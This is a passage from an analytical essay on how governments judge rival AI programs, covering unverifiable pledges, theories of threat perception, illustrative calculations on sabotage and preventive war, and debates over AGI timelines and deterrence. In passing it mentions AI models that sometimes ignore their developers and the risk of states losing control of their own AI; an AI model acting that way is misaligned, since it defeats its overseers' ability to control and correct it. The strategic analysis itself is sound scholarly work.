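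A government that broke a G20 agreement on AI would face some criticism at the next summit, but the G20 has no court and no power to impose penalties. Britain has not passed a dedicated AI law of its own because it wants international agreement first, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Passing a strict law before the negotiations would have been a more credible signal, because British companies would have had to obey it whether or not other countries followed.

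Whether a foreign state could detect a violation depends on the pledge. If a government reported no incidents for a year, it might have had none or might have hidden them. A pledge to keep humans in control is even harder to check from outside, because the control may consist of one officer approving decisions on a screen. If models sometimes ignore their developers, as the British institute warns, a government that had deliberately let an AI system act alone could blame a malfunction, and other governments might be unable to prove otherwise.

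A human could also order an AI system to attack another country, which would be consistent with human control. Like the Accord, the Compact is mainly about accidents. It could still be worth having, since the United States and China each have a selfish reason to honor the part about accidents.

Independent checks could become the most informative part of the Compact if the inspectors included foreigners. Governments would then have to decide how many secrets to risk, the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. Members could make cheating more expensive by opening their markets only to AI companies from countries that allowed the inspections. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behavior. Losing foreign customers might restrain a government that was only mildly tempted to cheat,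 but it would do little to restrain one that expected AI to give it control of the world.

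## Which kind of judgment would dominate when neither can be checked

A government that can neither measure its rival's AI nor rely on its rival's promises still has to decide how much to spend, what technology to sell and whether to prepare for war. Theories of how states judge one another give different predictions about what will guide those decisions.

### Three predictions

Realists expect a government that can't judge its rival's intentions or capabilities to assume the worst. Mearsheimer's argument starts from doubt about intentions, so doubt about capabilities as well should make a prudent government more fearful. It would ignore the rival's declared aims and plan against the most powerful AI program the rival might have. But officials would still need an estimate of how powerful that program could be, which realist theory doesn't provide. The worst case might be a rival six months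 ahead, or one that already has superintelligence, in which case it may be too late to prepare.

Yarhi-Milo's selective attention thesis implies that leaders and intelligence agencies will judge a rival's AI program by different evidence, though she studied missiles, armies and treaties and did not test the thesis on AI. If agencies rely on what they know best, they will count chips, cooling units and megawatts, and infer the rival's aims from the totals. Leaders will rely on meetings with their counterparts and on striking events, such as a cyberattack by an AI system.

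The extension is less certain for agencies than for leaders. Leaders already meet and form impressions of each other, but no agency has decades of experience with AI, as American agencies had with Soviet missiles. An agency that learned to test foreign models might trust test scores more than chip counts. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. An agency that did so would still know much more about China's capabilities than about its intentions.

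Leaders may also pay little attention to this evidence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction, because it remains theoretical and nobody has experience dealing with it. They think this complacency may make war less likely, but may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of their own AI.

Leaders' frequent talk of superintelligence at present is only weak evidence against this prediction. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so using the phrase doesn't show that a leader expects a machine to overturn the balance of power. We would learn more from what leaders were willing to give up because of the danger.

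Each of the three predictions could be true of different people in the same government. The defense ministry might plan for the worst while the intelligence agency counts chips and the president thinks the subject is overblown.

### Three doubts and a decision

Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: whether AI can give any country a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to trample its adversaries. Each doubt could affect what the adversary's government does, and an American official could have the same doubts about China.

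An official might think there is a 0.5 chance that such an advantage is possible, a 0.4 chance that the rival will get it if it is possible, and a 0.1 chance that the rival will use it to trample others if it does get it. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. These numbers are invented, but halving any one of them would halve the result.

If the official assumes the worst about the rival's intentions, the chance of use rises from 0.1 to 1 and the chance of disaster rises tenfold, to 0.2, although the official has learned nothing. Hidden capability matters even more. If the chance that the rival is on track could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.8, the chance of disaster ranges from 0.0025 to 0.04, a sixteenfold difference.

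Whether the capability estimate determines a decision depends on how much the measure being considered would itself harm the government. Suppose that being overpowered by the rival would do the government 1,000 units of harm, a preventive war 100, a campaign of sabotage 10 and tighter export controls 1, and that each measure would be certain to remove the danger. A war is then worthwhile only if the chance of being overpowered is above 0.1, while export controls are worthwhile if it is above 0.001.

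| Response | Chance of disaster that justifies it | Chance that the rival is on track must exceed, if the chance of use is 0.1 | The same, if the government assumes the worst about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Sabotage | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Preventive war | 0.1 | No chance is high enough | 0.2 |

The official's estimate of the rival's progress ranges from 0.05 to 0.8. Export controls make sense across that whole range, whatever the official thinks of the rival's intentions. The case for sabotage depends on the capability estimate if the official thinks the rival is probably harmless, but a government that assumes the worst about intentions would favor sabotage across the whole range. The decision to go to war depends first on intentions, because an official who sees a 0.1 chance that the rival would use a decisive advantage would not start a war even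 if the rival were certain to get one.

A government could therefore appear to judge its rival by capabilities in its everyday policies but still judge it by intentions in a crisis. A foreign observer could easily misread years of chip restrictions as a sign that the government had assumed the worst about its rival, when the restrictions had so few drawbacks that a much milder view would also have justified them.

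The example treats each estimate as if it changed independently, but people often infer intentions from capabilities. Suppose news of a breakthrough leads the official to raise the chance that the rival is on track from 0.4 to 0.8. This would double the chance of disaster, to 0.04, still well below the threshold for war. But if the official also takes the breakthrough as a sign of ambition and raises the chance of use from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of disaster reaches 0.12, and war begins to look worthwhile.

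Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction may ignore estimates of both the rival's capabilities and its intentions. They might put the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 0.01, and the chance that the rival would get it, if it is possible, at 0.8. Even if they assume the worst about the rival's intentions, the chance of disaster is then at most 0.008, which is too low to justify even sabotage.

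### Secret programs and preventive war

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) modeled how preventive war can start when a state can't see whether its rival is arming. New weapons take time to build, so the state has a chance to attack before they are ready. If it can see the rival's investment, the threat of attack is enough to deter that investment, and there is peace. If it can't, the rival may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons when it is too late to stop them. The state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that any program exists.

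A much simpler game shows how this can lead to mistaken wars. A state can spend 80 on a secret program that will be worth 100 if nobody attacks first. The program would cost its rival 1,000, and a preventive war would cost the rival 100. The state can't settle on never arming, because the rival would then never attack and arming would become profitable, or on always arming, because the rival would then always attack and the program would be wasted. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably, with the state arming 10% of the time and the rival attacking 20% of the time. Nine out of ten attacks would then hit a state that had not armed. If war cost the rival only 50, the state would arm 5% of the time, and 19 out of 20 attacks would be mistakes.

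The attacker in this game is certain that an armed rival would harm it. In terms of the three doubts, it sets the chance of use at 1 and is uncertain only about capability. *Hedging for Better Bets* instead models a declining state that doesn't know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. Limited containment, short of war, reduces the rising state's reward for pretending to be friendly, which makes its friendly behavior more believable. Preventive war is then rational only if the declining state knows that their goals are incompatible.

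If *Hedging for Better Bets* is right, doubt about a rival's intentions is a reason for caution, but Debs and Monteiro show that doubt about its capability can be a reason to attack. A government assessing a foreign AI program has both doubts. It is most likely to attack if officials stop asking about intentions, because hidden capability then leads them to attack, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

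Doubt about capability can also prevent war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that earlier models predicted too many wars because they assumed that states know how the balance of power will change, when states actually have to estimate this from past and present capabilities. A government that knew its rival would have a decisive advantage next year might attack now, but one that thinks the rival might fall behind has a good reason to wait. Hidden AI progress could therefore prevent an attack or provoke one, depending on what clear evidence would have shown.

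The political scientist David Lake, in a reply published by Duck of Minerva, doubted that uncertainty explains the Iraq War, the main example Debs and Monteiro use. He wrote that nearly everyone, and certainly everyone in the Bush administration, was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. He thought this belief mattered, not the facts. He also thought the administration had grossly underestimated the cost of governing Iraq after the invasion.

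Lake exaggerates the agreement, since the State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented on the nuclear program. But he identifies a danger that models of rational doubt leave out. Officials who can't check a rival's AI program may settle on 0.8 instead of considering the whole range from 0.05 to 0.8, and then stop looking for evidence. A hidden program also gives them little evidence that could prove them wrong.

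### Is the long wait or the speed more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps sees uncertainty as the main danger before AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she concludes that a long wait for AGI is riskier than a fast race because it gives states more chances to misjudge each other. She compares the wait to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and more visible progress would shorten the wait. AGI might then help governments predict how others will react to sanctions or a blockade, so they blunder into fewer crises.

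Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that transparency will be moderate, enough for governments and companies to follow each other's test results and the scale of their training. Both assumptions matter to her conclusion. If AGI is only a few years away, hurrying can't shorten the wait by much, and Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. If companies and governments hide their best work, faster progress may leave outsiders with more to guess about. Kreps notes that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides could be at a disadvantage.

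AGI probably would not be good at forecasting a rival's decisions either. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, thinks decisions to go to war will be among the hardest things for it to predict, because so many factors influence them and there are few historical examples to learn from. An AI system with access to every Chinese speech would also still lack information about what Xi had told his generals in private.

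Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He points out that the superpowers took a long time to develop the ideas and diplomatic contacts that steadied the Cold War, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. Automated weapons on both sides could also escalate a clash before anyone understood what was happening, much as automated trading contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

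Competition also affects safety. According to Brundage, companies used to hold some models back for many months, but by 2025 external testing often lasted only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that let them relax safeguards if competitors did.

Kreps and Brundage would have to settle how much hurrying through the ambiguous period raises the risk in each year. Nobody has measured the yearly risk at either pace, but suppose the slower pace carries a 2% chance of a disastrous misjudgment each year. The total risk is then about 33% over 20 years, compared with about 10% over five years at the same yearly risk. Shortening the period from 20 years to five would therefore be safer unless hurrying raised the yearly risk about fourfold, to nearly 8%.

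Secrecy makes Brundage's position stronger, because governments need time to discover their mistakes. American officials took about four years to establish that the missile gap did not exist. If a rival's AI improves greatly every few months, a government may have to act before it can discover a similar mistake. Kreps would answer that transparency is supposed to reveal such mistakes, but then her argument depends mostly on transparency, and without it the drawbacks of speed would outweigh the benefits.

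### What leaders believe about AGI

Mueller argues that peace depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Those beliefs affect both conditions for the AI race to cause a war, which are that it gives some leader a reason to attack, such as fear or overconfidence, and that deterrence fails.

James Fearon, also in the collection, thinks that AGI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's forces in a first strike. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker can't rehearse the attack under real conditions. This is a strong argument for doubting that a decisive advantage is possible, but it will only prevent an attack if leaders in Washington and Beijing accept it. A leader who thinks the rival's AI is about to make his country's missiles useless may act on that belief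 even if Fearon is right.

Mueller therefore advises the country leading the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He admits that the American government has relatively little influence over how AGI is described, because companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to make it sound as powerful as possible. A foreign intelligence agency could then treat a chief executive's boast to investors as evidence.

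*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which people formed such judgments. Participants, acting as advisers to the American president, read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have crossed the threshold to AGI and so wanted government support. RAND ran the scenario six times.

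The participants argued about whether the technical claims were true and whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

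The exercise gives some support to Mueller, since people with the same information recommended different policies depending on what they believed about AGI. We can't infer from it whether they would have judged China by its capabilities or its intentions, because the intelligence reports already described what China planned to do. A real president might not have such a report, or might not believe it. Participants also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

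Some formal models treat beliefs as decisive. In a model from RAND, each state decides whether to speed up AGI development by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Two governments with identical laboratories could therefore make opposite choices if they perceive those benefits or risks differently.

### A deterrent that depends on detection

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter each other from seeking superintelligence alone, through what they call "mutually assured AI malfunction". *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) discusses their proposal. Under the proposal, if any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage its program, and knowing this should keep states from trying.

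The AI proposal takes its name from mutually assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence requires less of governments. A government that has suffered a nuclear attack knows it and usually has a good idea who did it. Under the AI proposal, a government has to recognize a research program as a bid for dominance before the program succeeds, which requires seeing the rival's capability and judging what the program is for.

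Suppose that a successful secret bid is worth 1,000 to a state and that it would lose 200 if its rival discovered and sabotaged the program. To deter the bid, the rival would need a better than 83% chance of discovering it. No published method for watching a foreign AI program comes near that rate for a bid that relies on training methods, although a bid that needed a huge new data center would be much easier to spot.

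Michael Mazarr makes a related objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He finds it hard to imagine that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. He also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

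Supporters of the proposal could answer that a vague threshold has some value. Mueller notes that a state can safely approach a clearly marked red line, whereas a less precise threat might keep it further away. But a vague threshold only deters a state that knows it is approaching something forbidden, and a company that thinks it is building a better coding assistant may not realize that a foreign government sees its work as a bid for world domination.

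Sabotage also demands less of a state than war, which makes the threat easier to believe but mistakes more likely. In the example with three doubts, a 0.02 chance of disaster was enough to justify sabotage, even though the official thought the rival was very likely harmless. A government reasoning this way would attack many programs that posed no danger to it. The victims might not regard the sabotage as minor.

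*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. It finds that in a single round each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would grow richer by cooperating. Neither government in the model needs to estimate the other's capabilities or intentions to make this choice, so neither kind of judgment dominates.

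The answer depends on the payoffs Root chose. When he adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes, competition gets worse. When he adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its developers want, cooperation becomes possible. A government's view of those shared dangers could then matter more than its view of its rival.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

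Experts disagree widely about this. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, sets out the conditions that make a preventive war more or less tempting and applies them to AGI development. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

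Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate its rival's AI program, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". China might not even want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what they needed and try to make better use of it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI system built by a private company.

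These reasons change the earlier calculation, which assumed that a war was sure to succeed. Suppose an attack has only a 50% chance of stopping the rival's program, and a 20% chance of leading to a nuclear war as bad as being trampled. The attack then makes sense only if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.6. An official who assumes the worst about the rival's intentions, and puts the chance that it is on track at 0.8, would estimate the chance of disaster at only 0.4. A government could therefore hold a very dark view of its rival and still decide not to attack, much as Mearsheimer opposed the war in Iraq.

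The risk of an attack is still not zero, even if it is low. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's best AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so the AI race could also make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Leaders might then be fighting over both territory and AI, and historians would have trouble separating the two motives.

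Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason is that a state with AGI knows from experience that the technology works and how much power it brings, so it may fear a rival's version more. If so, the risk of an attack would continue after the first country reached AGI.

Smaller attacks are harder to rule out. A state might corrupt a rival's software, bribe an engineer or damage a power line, and hope nobody finds out who did it. Mueller observes that such attacks are hard to deter with threats of retaliation, though those that are easy to hide may also achieve less. They could still cause a larger conflict if the victim identified the attacker or blamed the wrong state.

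*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. These measures would help even if American officials misjudged the rival. If better defenses reduced the worst possible loss from 1,000 to 300, the chance of disaster needed to justify a war with losses of 100 would rise from 0.1 to 0.33. The government would then have more room for error in judging the rival. But good defenses take money and time, and nobody yet knows which AI-enabled weapons they would have to stop.

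### Observations that would favor each prediction

| Prediction | What would favor it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments assume the worst | Plans follow the most powerful program the rival could have, and reassuring actions do not change them | A government relaxes after a promise or a change of leader, while the rival's program keeps growing |
| Agencies count, while leaders go by meetings and striking events | Agencies change their estimates after new figures on chips or test scores, and leaders change theirs after a summit or an attack | Both change their minds at the same time and give the same reason |
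| Leaders dismiss the danger | Neither new figures nor warnings affect budgets or military plans | A leader accepts a large cost to reduce the danger before any disaster has happened |

Expensive decisions would be the most informative. Either a mildly suspicious government or a terrified one might impose export controls, so they do little to show which prediction is right. If leaders closed profitable data centers or spent heavily to move them underground, that would show they took the danger seriously, though it alone would not show why.

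Events that produce conflicting evidence would help too. If a Chinese company with few chips released the best model in the world, an agency that judged by hardware should be slow to raise its estimate of Chinese capability, while one that tested models should raise it within days. If Xi made a generous offer at a summit during a large Chinese build-up, a government of consistent realists would ignore it, but the selective attention thesis predicts that an American president would become less worried and the agencies would not.

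Settling the dispute between Kreps and Brundage requires different evidence. A series of near misses during slow and secretive progress would support Kreps, while near misses soon after sudden advances, when both sides knew roughly what the other had, would support Brundage.

Researchers can learn something before the archives open. CNAS recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. The organizers could randomly give some participants reports of a large Chinese program with mild official statements, and others reports of a small program with threatening ones. In a third version, they could provide neither report and see what participants asked for first. If each group included former leaders and former intelligence analysts, researchers could also compare the two directly, which the experiments on costly signals have not allowed.
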